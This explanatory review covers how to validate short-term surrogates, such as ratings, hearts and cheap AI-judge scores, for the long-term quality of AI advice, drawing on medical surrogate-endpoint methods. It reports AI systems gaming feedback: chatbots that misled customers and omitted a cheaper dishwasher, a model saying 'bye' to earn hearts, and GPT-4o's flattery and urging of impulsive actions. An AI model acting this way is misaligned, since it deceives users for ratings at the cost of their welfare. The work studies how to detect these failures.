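Training a chatbot on immediate feedback made customer satisfaction almost perfect but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. The harm was greater when the chatbot could try new answers and have them scored, as one would expect if more searching finds more ways to please customers. In restaurant and course advice, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while feedback given in hindsight raised utility.

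Hindsight helps because a rating given straight after the conversation depends on what the customer expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence. The chatbot cannot change whether a television actually has 8K resolution. The simulated outcome is produced separately from the conversation, so being more persuasive does not help the chatbot, even when the simulation makes mistakes. Utility was still positive (0.12) when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, though less accurately.

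Liang and colleagues then tested two 8-billion-parameter chatbots on 200 people, who each handled one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep the item or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
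| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the item) | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. Training also changed how informative those ratings were about people's choices. People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot a better first rating tended to have chosen better, but the other chatbot's first ratings had no significant link to utility.

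People also gave lower ratings than the simulated customer did. Their first rating of 3.74 is about 0.37 on the rescaled range, far below the 0.95 in the simulated tests, although those tests used a different model. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated customer always preferred the same chatbot as the majority of 30 people, so it may be more reliable at judging which of two chatbots is better than at judging how good either one is.

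The purchases were imaginary, and participants could learn the outcome from a table within minutes. Hindsight also doesn't show people how the alternatives would have turned out, which would matter more for the clerk. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot described the $950 model as the only one with them and omitted a suitable one at $770. The customer got adjustable racks and never learned about the cheaper machine, so had no reason to complain. Someone who resigns on an assistant's advice likewise finds out what the new job is like, but not how staying would have turned out.

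### Hearts and thumbs in live products

Meta has trained its chatbot on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose as their surrogate the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active again in their second week, and this link was stronger than for thumbs up. The researchers also had a model that predicted hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried those versions.

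But none of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
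| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot had learned to say goodbye because, in the old data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. People often leave one as they finish a pleasant conversation. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, which seems worse for someone who wants advice. The gains in hearts were largest in emotional uses, including relationship support.

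Hearts went up in the live test, so the surrogate predicted what it was built to predict. The test didn't measure whether people came back, so it doesn't show whether hearts were still linked to returning after the training. Returning to a chatbot is also only a surrogate for being better off. Han and colleagues limited the damage by keeping the weight on hearts low.

OpenAI had a more public case of this when it released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

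The GPT‑4o update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It also acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

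OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. None of them tested for sycophancy, and the other automated tests looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the measure it had just used to train it. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable user data, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

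This account is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no test of the thumbs data alone. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and no one knows what happened to the people who took the model's advice that weekend.

There is also evidence that preference training gets too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

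By contrast, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to the preferences, using a mathematical model that assumes the preference model has unlimited data. Both results can be right, since a model can pick up most of its sycophancy early and still become more sycophantic if the people rating it reward agreement. How much they reward it varies. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested at Anthropic neither favoured nor discouraged risky answers. Yang and colleagues studied models of 3 to 8 billion parameters using published preference data, not live thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from hundreds of millions of users.

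### A newspaper that aimed at long-term revenue

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The *Boston Globe* had already tried something comparable with its subscribers and could check the result. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* describes an experiment in August 2018 in which the newspaper cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The newspaper assigned the discount at random, with a higher probability for people who seemed likely to cancel.

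The researchers wanted a rule for deciding which subscribers should get future discounts. A discount loses money at once and pays off only if it keeps someone who would have left, so early revenue is a misleading target. They built a surrogate index from six months of each person's revenue and reading, then had a computer search for the rule with the highest predicted revenue. Training an assistant similarly involves optimising against a surrogate.

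Once 18 months had passed, they compared rules using the revenue that subscribers had actually brought in.

| What the rule was designed to maximise | Result, judged by actual 18-month revenue |
|---|---|
| Revenue in the first one to six months | No detectable gain over giving no discounts |
| Predicted 18-month revenue, from one month of data | No detectable gain over giving no discounts |
| Predicted 18-month revenue, from two to six months of data | Clear gain over giving no discounts |
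| Actual 18-month revenue | About $8 more per subscriber than the rule from six months of predictions (95% interval: $5 less to $24 more) |

The rule built on six months of data came close to the one built on the real outcome, and the two agreed on 72% of subscribers. One month of data was too little because the discount was still running, so subscribers had not yet reacted to the price going back up. The interval is wide enough that the six-month rule could be moderately worse, but the newspaper could use it a year earlier.

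As with the choice between assistants, the index could be wrong about the size of a discount's effect and still lead to the right decision, provided the sign was correct. Actual long-term revenue is also not always the best basis for a rule, because unrelated events make it noisy. *Doing More with Less* (Huang and Ascarza, 2024) proposes using short-term signals to repair rules that fail when companies build them on long-term outcomes.

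The *Globe*'s rule had little room to exploit the index because it only determined whether a subscriber got a discount, and the experiment had already shown how subscribers responded in both cases. It couldn't reword the email or make people click on articles they didn't want to read. An assistant in training keeps writing new sentences, and some of them will earn high ratings in ways that past data don't cover.

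Even with so few options, the researchers expected the rule to go out of date. When the newspaper used it in July 2019, on about 95,000 subscribers and with six different offers, they kept some randomness in who got which offer so they could learn a new rule. They found signs that subscribers' responses had changed in the intervening year, and based the next rule on the new data alone. They estimated the benefit of the two rules at $4 million to $5 million over three years, but that figure is a forecast from the index. It also counts only the newspaper's revenue, and the experiment did not measure whether subscribers were glad they had stayed.

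## Can simulations or automated judges replace the wait?

The *Boston Globe* had to wait at least two months for data that supported a useful rule. Two newer methods need only the text of the advice, so a company could apply them on the day it finishes a model. One simulates the life of someone who follows the assistant's advice. The other has a second AI model score the answers, then uses the scores to predict a verdict that is more expensive to obtain.

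### Simulating a lifetime of financial advice

The simulated outcomes that Liang and colleagues used for training were single purchases. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated up to 68 years of saving, spending and investing. They first asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to a chatbot, one describing their finances, one asking for advice on spending, and one asking for advice on investing. Among the 952 people whose messages passed the quality checks, the descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

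The simulation has 1,000 imaginary people, who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each year of each life has four steps:

1. The program picks the messages of a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces any personal figures with the imaginary person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 replies in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into dollar amounts to spend and to put into safe savings, diversified share funds, individual shares and other risky assets such as gold or cryptocurrency.
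4. The program randomly draws the person's pay, any job change and the returns on each asset, which determine where they start the next year.

Choukhmane and colleagues use American survey data for the chances of losing or changing a job and for what happens to pay afterwards. In their simulation, safe savings earn 2% a year. Shares earn 6.4 percentage points more on average, as they did in the United States between 1925 and 2006, but with large swings. They also assume that share prices are unrelated to whether someone loses their job, and that nobody can borrow.

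One published example shows how the conversion into dollars can go wrong. The imaginary person is 26 and takes home $62,223 a year. The message came from someone who finds it hard to justify spending and wants to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested investing 15–25% of income and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account reserved for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $12,445 for share funds and $5,400 for safe savings. The $5,400 equals twelve payments of $450, the midpoint of the fun money, so GPT-5 Mini seems to have counted money for going out as savings. Mistakes like this probably don't explain the main results, because the overall patterns were similar when GPT-5.2 gave dollar amounts directly.

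Those results mostly favoured the advice. In every age group, more than 20% of the people surveyed had less than $10,000, and a third owned no shares. In the simulation, almost everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30, and nearly all owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. They had accumulated over $1 million by retirement and gradually reduced the fraction they held in shares after 45, in line with standard economic theory.

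The simulation also exposed faults that a thumbs up could hardly reveal. When people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 told them to cut their spending by a similar proportion even if they had plenty saved. In retirement, more than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were 4% of savings or less, so people spent their savings more slowly than the theory advises. Reproducing the advice in an economic model required a discount factor of 1.034, which means that people care slightly more about their well-being next year than this year. Economists assume that most people have a factor below 1. The researchers' more detailed prompt lowered the factor to 0.99 and made spending steadier.

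Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the exercise with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and found much the same patterns. This makes the findings more general, but it also means the simulation is of little use for choosing among these models.

### Why women's prompts led to less wealth

When the simulation used only messages written by women, average wealth at 60 was about $60,000 (4.1%) lower than when it used only messages written by men. The amounts saved were almost the same. The difference arose mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended putting 2.94 percentage points less of people's wealth into shares in response to the women's messages.

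This could be because women asked different questions or because the model responded differently to women. To separate these explanations, the researchers took the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The table shows the estimated change in the proportion of wealth that GPT-5.2 recommended holding in diversified share funds, relative to a message written by a man and labelled as a man's.

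| | Labelled "man" | Labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a man | 0 | −0.54 points |
| Written by a woman | −0.96 points | −1.50 points |

About two-thirds of the combined difference therefore came from what people wrote and one-third from the label. Men wrote more about shares and investment strategies, and women more about debt and safe savings. Race labels made no clear difference to the recommended investments.

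These fractions may not apply to the $60,000, because the experiment measured one year's advice and the wealth gap builds up over decades. The experiment also stated gender explicitly, while ordinary messages may contain subtler clues.

Lower average wealth also does not show that women got worse advice. Shares earn more in the simulation because they are riskier, so anyone who holds fewer will end up with less on average. Holding fewer may still suit a cautious person. The effect of the gender label is harder to defend, because the messages were otherwise identical, including anything they said about risk. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may have used gender to guess people's attitudes to risk or reproduced a stereotype.

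### If people follow only some of the advice

Everyone in the simulation does exactly what the assistant recommends, every year, for life, so Choukhmane and colleagues describe their results as the effect of following advice rather than of receiving it. The repetition seems to matter a lot. By their figures, applying the advice once to the people surveyed would raise the average fraction of wealth in shares by about 5 percentage points, while following it for life raises that fraction by as much as 40 points.

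Multiplying the benefit by the proportion of advice that people follow wouldn't correct for this, because it matters which advice they ignore. Suppose someone is told to save the same amount every year from 22 to 64 and earns a steady 5%. Ignoring the advice for the first ten years would leave them with 44% less at retirement. Ignoring it for the last ten would leave them with only 9% less, even though they followed it for the same number of years in both cases.

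Which adviser is better can depend on how fully people follow the advice. Suppose that saving 12% of income would be best for someone. One assistant recommends 12% and another recommends 20%, so a simulation that assumes perfect obedience ranks the first higher. But if people save only half of what they are told to, the first assistant's users save 6% and the second's save 10%, which is closer to the best rate. Choukhmane and colleagues note that high savings targets might make up for people's tendency to fall short. A simulation that assumes perfect obedience also gives an assistant no credit for advice that people find easier to accept, which is the opposite of the weakness in user ratings.

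There is little evidence on what people do with such advice over time. Choukhmane and colleagues cite Moss and colleagues' early study of investors who used an AI-powered adviser. The investors acted on its recommendations, but those who intervened more got worse returns for the risk they took. The link may not be causal, since people might intervene more when their investments are already doing badly.

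### If the economic model is wrong

The predicted wealth depends heavily on how well shares perform. As a rough check, suppose someone saves the same sum for 43 years, keeps 65% of it in shares and pays the model's 21% tax on returns. They would retire with about 35% less if shares earned 3.2 percentage points more than safe savings instead of 6.4. The advice would be the same and might still be better than what most people do now, but its benefit would be much smaller.

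A wrong assumption can also make good advice look bad. For people aged 25 to 45, GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares than would be best under the economic model. In that model, young people can take large risks with their savings because a fall in the stock market doesn't threaten their pay. If recessions tend to lower share prices and put people out of work at the same time, the assistant's caution is easier to justify. People in the model also get no satisfaction from leaving money to their children, so slow spending in retirement looks like a mistake.

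Other kinds of advice have no effect in the simulation. "Debt" was one of the most common words in people's messages, but the simulation treats a credit-card payment as ordinary spending, so someone who followed advice to pay off a high-interest card would seem to gain nothing. The simulation also gives all diversified funds the same return, so it couldn't detect an assistant that began steering people towards funds with higher fees. De Silva told Blumberg (*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, 2026) that AI developers may have an incentive to get people to buy certain products.

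The simulation can't answer the clerk's question either, because the people in it change jobs at random and never decide to resign. A researcher could add that choice and estimate its benefit from the pay rises of past job changers. But many of them probably moved because they had a better offer, so their pay rises would be weak evidence about resigning without one. Simulations are more convincing for saving than for careers or relationships, because much of the result of saving follows from the arithmetic of compound returns.

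### Calibrating a cheap judge

An automated judge can score advice on any subject. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, adapt the surrogate index to this purpose, with a cheap model's scores as the early measurement and a more expensive verdict as the outcome to predict. Their method works as follows:

1. The cheap judge scores every answer from every assistant.
2. The researcher obtains costly labels for a small sample of one assistant's answers.
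3. From this sample, the researcher fits a curve that converts a score into an expected label. A higher score can never lower the prediction, although the method can also adjust for the length of the answer, since AI judges tend to favour long ones.
4. The researcher applies the curve to all of the scores and averages the predictions for each assistant.

In the main test, five systems answered 4,961 questions that people had asked chatbots on a public comparison site. One was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The others were a second run of the same model, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and a system told to give poor and confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 provided labels at about 16 times the price.

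The method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly with labels for 5% of one system's answers, or about 250. It cost about $4, compared with $55 for labelling everything. On average, it ranked 94% of pairs correctly across all the sample sizes and labelling rates that Landesberg and Narayan tried. Raw scores from the cheap judge ranked 91% correctly, so calibration improved the ranking only modestly. The task was also fairly easy, because four of the ten possible pairs included the deliberately bad system.

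Calibration made a much bigger difference to estimates of how good each system was. The 95% confidence intervals from raw scores never contained the true average. The cheap judge marked on a different scale from GPT-5, and scoring more answers only narrowed the interval around the wrong number. After calibration, with an allowance for uncertainty in the curve itself, about 95% of the intervals contained the true average, as they should. (These figures leave out the deliberately bad system.)

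However, the "true average" came from GPT-5's ratings. Nobody in this test took any advice, and the researchers measured no long-term outcome. The results show that a small sample of one model's ratings can calibrate another model's scores. If both models were biased towards confident advice to resign, the calibrated scores would be too, and no check against GPT-5 would reveal it. Landesberg and Narayan state that they assume the costly label reflects what people value.

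A smaller experiment in the same paper used a more objective label, whether code passed its tests. For systems that passed the audit described below, calibration reduced the error by 32–84% when at least 10% of answers had labels. But code passes or fails within seconds, so it is very different from career advice.

### Auditing each new assistant

A curve fitted to one assistant may not suit the next if, for example, the new one has learned to flatter. Instead of assuming comparability, Landesberg and Narayan label a few answers from each new assistant, and suggest 50 to 200. They then use the fact that

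true average − predicted average = average of (label − prediction)

If the right-hand side is zero, the forecast for that assistant is correct on average. In the main test, the three ordinary alternatives to the original system passed this audit. The deliberately bad one failed because the curve overrated its answers by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When an assistant fails, Landesberg and Narayan advise recalibrating or declining to report how good it is. The audit also detected that a model judging its own code overrated it by 0.065.

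The audit is a weaker test than the Prentice criterion, because errors can cancel out. A judge might overrate an assistant's advice to people who have already decided and underrate its advice to everyone else, and still be right on average. A small audit can also miss a real error. If the errors on individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit of 100 answers would have a margin of error of about ±0.04, which could easily exceed the difference between two good assistants.

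*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) points out a more basic limitation: an average error near zero is possible without using the judge at all. If the average label is 0.75, someone who predicts 0.75 for every answer will pass the audit and have no idea which answers are good. Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, a judge that accepts almost everything looks accurate when most answers are right. What matters is how much more often it accepts good answers than bad ones:

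share of good answers = (acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

The true acceptance rate is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of bad answers it accepts. If these are 95% and 85%, the formula divides by their difference, 0.1, so an error of 2 percentage points in the overall acceptance rate becomes an error of 20 points in the result.

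The correction also fails if those rates differ between assistants. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of good advice in short conversations but only 40% in long ones, and 10% of bad advice in both. Two assistants each give good advice 60% of the time, but one has short conversations and the other long ones. The judge accepts 55% of the first assistant's advice and 28% of the second's. Correcting both with the rates from short conversations gives the correct 60% for the first but 24% for the second.

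These figures are invented, but the problem occurs in practice. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites. Three AI judges recognised 84–88% of successes among the shortest attempts but only 18–48% among the longest. The paper also reports a partly simulated comparison of four agents, in which correcting every agent's score with the same error rates never ranked them correctly in 250 repetitions. The largest bias was about 25 percentage points.

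To remove the judge's bias, Ameur and colleagues have people check a random sample of every agent's work and add the average error found there to the judge's prediction. Because the sample is random, this works even if the judge is poor, though a poor judge makes the estimate less precise. In the comparison of four agents, the largest bias fell below 0.3 percentage points. Checking results repeatedly and stopping once they look decisive can still mislead, so the researchers also provide intervals that allow for this. Those intervals require the agent to stay the same throughout, which is hard to ensure for assistants that companies keep updating.

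### What could follow-up refute?

Both methods make assumptions that data from real users could contradict, but the data would have to be different.

| | Simulated lives | Calibrated judges |
|---|---|---|
| What the method measures now | How much the assistant tells people to spend, save and invest | A cheap model's score for each answer |
| What it assumes | People follow the advice every year, and jobs and markets behave as in the model | The costly label reflects what is good for people, and scores predict it equally well for each assistant |
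| What could count against it within a year | People who get the advice save much less than predicted | People randomly given higher-rated advice are no better off |
| What could count against it only later | People save as predicted but still run short in retirement | An early benefit of higher-rated advice fades or reverses |

The simulation is easier to test in stages because it predicts dollar amounts for every year. After twelve months, researchers could use bank records to check whether people were saving as much as the assistant had recommended. They could also check the assumptions about jobs and share prices against past data, without waiting for results from people who had used an AI. If the forecasts were wrong, researchers would have a good chance of finding which part had failed.

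Landesberg and Narayan's main results concern how well one model's scores predict another's, so following up with users could not refute them. The study did not test the further claim that GPT-5's verdicts identify advice that improves people's lives, which a follow-up could refute.

A company could make the method more relevant by replacing GPT-5's verdict with life satisfaction after five years and calibrating the cheap judge on old conversations whose outcomes are known. But auditing a new assistant requires labels for that assistant's own advice. GPT-5 can supply labels the same day, while the company would have to wait five years for data on life satisfaction. It could audit against people's situation after three months instead, but that measure would be another surrogate that needs validation.

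## What would it take to validate a surrogate for advice quality?

Before medical researchers let a three-month measure replace a five-year one, they compare the two across many randomised trials. Buyse, Molenberghs and their colleagues developed the usual method after their 1998 paper on the Prentice criterion, and *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* describes it as the gold standard. The method examines two associations. The individual-level association is whether people who do better on the surrogate also do better in the long run. The trial-level association is whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the long-term outcome.

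### Individual-level and trial-level association

Breast cancer research provides one surrogate that passed both tests and one that passed only the test about people. A pathological complete response means that no cancer remains at surgery after drug treatment to shrink the tumour. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The figures come from *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*.

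| Surrogate | Outcome it would replace | Trials (patients) | Individual-level association | Trial-level R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response | Survival without relapse or other setbacks | 12 (11,955) | Responders had setbacks at 44% of the rate of others | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| Disease-free survival | Overall survival | 8 (21,480) | Correlation of 0.90 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |

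R² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that treatment effects on the surrogate account for. Patients with a complete response clearly did better, but knowing how much a treatment raised the response rate was almost no help in predicting how much it would reduce relapses. Disease-free survival could save years of waiting. In these trials, a fifth of patients had relapsed or died after about six years, while it took about 13 years for a fifth to die. (The R² of 0.85 leaves out one trial with an unusual result.)

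Direct effects and common causes can both produce a strong individual-level association alongside a weak trial-level one, as in the invented cases of displaced friends and cheerful temperaments. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* adds a third explanation, which it considers the most important: people react to the surrogate. A doctor who finds cancer remaining at surgery may prescribe stronger drugs, and the patient may then catch up with those who had a complete response. A clerk who is unhappy three months after taking an assistant's advice may go to a careers adviser and be fine in the end. The early difference between two assistants would then overstate the later one, even if early satisfaction does affect later life.

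*Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (2025) describes a two-stage method for calculating the trial-level association. Researchers first estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome in each trial, then fit a line through these pairs of estimates.

Both estimates contain sampling error, which spreads the points out more than the true effects would. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* corrects for this by subtraction:

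variance of true effects = variance of estimated effects − average sampling variance

The covariance between early and late effects needs the same correction, because both estimates come from the same people. If one group happens to include more cheerful people, it will score higher at both three months and five years. Across many small trials, these chance differences could produce an apparent trial-level association even if no treatment had any effect. The risk is greatest where true effects are small, as they seem to be for advice.

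The method also needs many trials. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, puts the minimum at ten. The study had data from only two, so it grouped the hospitals by region and treated the 28 groups as separate trials.

### The surrogate threshold effect

To judge whether a particular early result is large enough to trust, a company needs more than a correlation. For this, researchers calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts, with 95% confidence, some benefit in the outcome.

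In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, part of a project called SABRE, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) calculated how much an osteoporosis drug must raise hip bone density to predict fewer fractures. They plotted each trial's effect on hip bone density after two years against its effect on fractures, then drew a line with 95% prediction limits. The threshold is the point where even the pessimistic limit shows fewer fractures than on placebo. For fractures other than those visible only on an X-ray, a drug has to raise hip density by 2.04 percentage points more than placebo does.

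A small trial measures a treatment's early effect less precisely than a large one, so the effect has to be larger to predict a long-term benefit. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* calculates that, to predict longer survival, a treatment would have to cut the rate of relapse or death by 54% in a relatively small trial and by 34% in a large one.

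SABRE's rule compares a trial's average effect with the threshold, whatever the trial's size. Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, tested the rule by drawing simulated trials of 100 to 1,000 people from real ones. The rule's results became stable at about 500 people. In larger simulated trials, the rule agreed with the drug's known effect on spinal fractures at least 90% of the time for 9 of the 11 original studies. A stricter rule, requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the threshold, reached that level of agreement for only 7, presumably because it rejected more drugs that worked.

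### How strict should the standard be?

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) has some of the strictest rules for surrogates. Under its *General Methods* (2025), IQWiG normally considers a surrogate only if researchers have validated it in a sufficiently narrow group of patients and for comparable treatments, such as drugs that work in a similar way. It expects a high correlation at both the patient and trial levels but gives priority to the trial level because it judges treatments.

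The current rules give no numerical cut-offs, but researchers still use those from IQWiG's *Surrogatendpunkte in der Onkologie* (2011), a report on surrogates in cancer research. According to a summary by the hospital group Gesundheit Nord, a surrogate can be used to prove a benefit if its trial-level correlation is above 0.85, and is unfit for use if the correlation is below 0.70. Between those values, a treatment's effect on the surrogate has to exceed the threshold effect.

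The lower end of the correlation's confidence interval has to reach 0.85, which is hard to achieve. For disease-free survival in breast cancer, the interval for R² starts at 0.67, equivalent to a correlation of 0.82, so even this successful surrogate falls into the middle category. By a standard approximation, an observed correlation of 0.90 would require about 85 trials for the interval to start at 0.85.

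Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, simulated how often a good surrogate would pass. Passing was always easiest using the threshold effect. But with five trials of 1,000 patients each, and treatments that reduced both kinds of event by 30%, a good surrogate passed this way only about 40% of the time. Both authors work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which would benefit from looser rules, but the result is believable because five data points are plainly too few to estimate a line reliably.

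In December 2025, the US FDA accepted hip bone density as a "validated" surrogate, its highest grade, although the measure might not meet IQWiG's upper cut-off (FDA, 2025). In Vilaca and colleagues' analysis, the R² for fractures other than those visible only on an X-ray was 0.71, a correlation of about 0.84. The FDA's decision covers only the percentage change in total hip density over 24 months, in late-stage trials of postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture.

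SABRE took 12 years. Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* reports that it combined 50 trials with more than 150,000 participants. All the data already existed, but different companies and research groups held them, and the team spent years finding datasets and negotiating for them on a total budget of about $2 million. No company had much reason to pay, since its competitors could also use the surrogate. AI companies would have the same lack of incentive, and they do not yet have 50 trials to combine.

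### A study design for career advice

Researchers should choose one kind of advice and one long-term outcome before they recruit anyone. For example, they could study employed people who are deciding whether to resign, and measure their life satisfaction after five years on a scale of 0 to 10. The surrogate would be their answer to the same question after three months. If the researchers recorded ten outcomes and chose one afterwards, they could probably find one that matched the surrogate by chance. A surrogate validated for advice about resigning would not necessarily work for advice about pensions, where good advice may not affect people's mood for decades.

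The study then needs many randomised comparisons, of three kinds.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A new assistant and the one it would replace | Which model should the company offer? |
| An assistant and a human careers adviser | Can the assistant do the adviser's job? |
| An assistant and no advice from the study | Does consulting the assistant help at all? |

Many people in the no-advice group will ask another chatbot, and researchers can't prevent this. They should record it but still analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Removing people who found advice elsewhere would leave a group of unusually patient or confident people.

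The assistants also have to differ enough to show how their effects on the surrogate relate to their effects on the long-term outcome. Carrell and West could learn little about how professors' two effects were related because the professors were so alike. The researchers could add versions instructed to be blunter, more cautious or more encouraging. A deliberately flattering version would be the most informative, since flattery is a likely reason for the surrogate to stop predicting the outcome, but an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to let it advise people about resigning. Models that companies have already released would provide some variety without this problem.

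Dividing one large trial into regions, as the leukaemia researchers did, is a poor substitute for testing more assistants. It shows whether the regions where the advice works better early on are also the ones where it works better later. But a company wants to know whether early results will predict later ones for the next assistant, and 28 regions that all used the same assistant provide little evidence about that.

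Early and late measurements must come from the same people, which means keeping in touch with them for five years. Levitt received six-month surveys for only 36% of the coin tosses. Paying participants would help. It would also help to ask at the start for permission to use tax and employment records, which could at least show how much people earn after they stop replying. The researchers should contact everyone, including people who have stopped using the company's products, because the advice may have served those people badly.

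Three-month satisfaction may be too crude by itself, since someone who resigns to retrain could be short of money and worried at that point. The researchers could combine several early measurements into a surrogate index and test it as if it were a single surrogate. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* builds the index by predicting individual people's outcomes, of which there are thousands. It warns that choosing the combination with the highest trial-level correlation would instead fit the quirks of a few trials (its own application, to COVID-19 vaccines, had six independent ones). The trial-level test remains valid even if the surrogacy assumption is false, because it compares the index with actual long-term effects.

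### Predicting comparisons the model has not seen

A line usually fits the points used to draw it better than it fits new ones, so the researchers should leave out one comparison at a time, fit the line to the others and predict the missing result. The bladder cancer researchers did this for every trial, and each actual result fell within its 95% prediction interval. They also predicted that patients in a separate Spanish trial who got chemotherapy after surgery would die at 0.53 times the rate of the others, with a prediction interval from 0.34 to 0.83. The actual figure was 0.38. That counts as a success, but the interval was so wide that a benefit less than a third as large would have counted too.

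For AI advice, leaving out one comparison at a time is too easy a test. Two versions of the same model may give nearly identical advice, so researchers could predict the result for the version left out from the one left in. They should leave out a whole generation of models, or everything from one company. Better still, they could publish their forecasts for the newest models before the long-term results are available.

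Researchers should count how many results fall inside the forecast intervals and check whether the forecasts beat a simple rule, such as always predicting the average effect. Even if the 95% intervals really captured only 80% of results, there would be a 7% chance that at least 19 of 20 results fell inside them.

Harms need to be measured separately because a surrogate for benefit can easily miss them. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describe a trial of the drug venetoclax for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The drug delayed the cancer's growth, which was the trial's main measure, but more patients died. The investigators found this because they also counted deaths, and they ended the trial early. A study of career advice should also count people who run out of money, become depressed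 or lose touch with friends, regardless of average satisfaction.

It should also report separate results for a few groups chosen in advance, such as people with no savings and people who had already decided to resign, because an assistant that pleases people who have decided but harms the undecided could still lie exactly on the line for the whole population.

### A worked example

Suppose the researchers have completed 20 comparisons, with about 2,200 people in each group still answering after five years. (All the figures here are invented.) Across the comparisons, the effect on life satisfaction at five years is 0.4 times the effect at three months, and a forecast for a new assistant has a standard error of 0.06. The 95% prediction interval is

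0.4 × effect at three months ± 1.96 × 0.06

The interval lies entirely above zero only if the effect at three months is greater than

1.96 × 0.06 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 0.29

This is the surrogate threshold effect. A new assistant that raises satisfaction by 0.2 points at three months falls short of it. The forecast gain at five years is 0.08, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.20, so the assistant may have no benefit or do slight harm. A three-month gain of 0.3 would be just enough, because the forecast would be 0.12 and the interval would start barely above zero.

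It helps to know where the 0.06 comes from.

| Source of error | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Assistants with the same early effect differ in their long-term effect | 0.05 |
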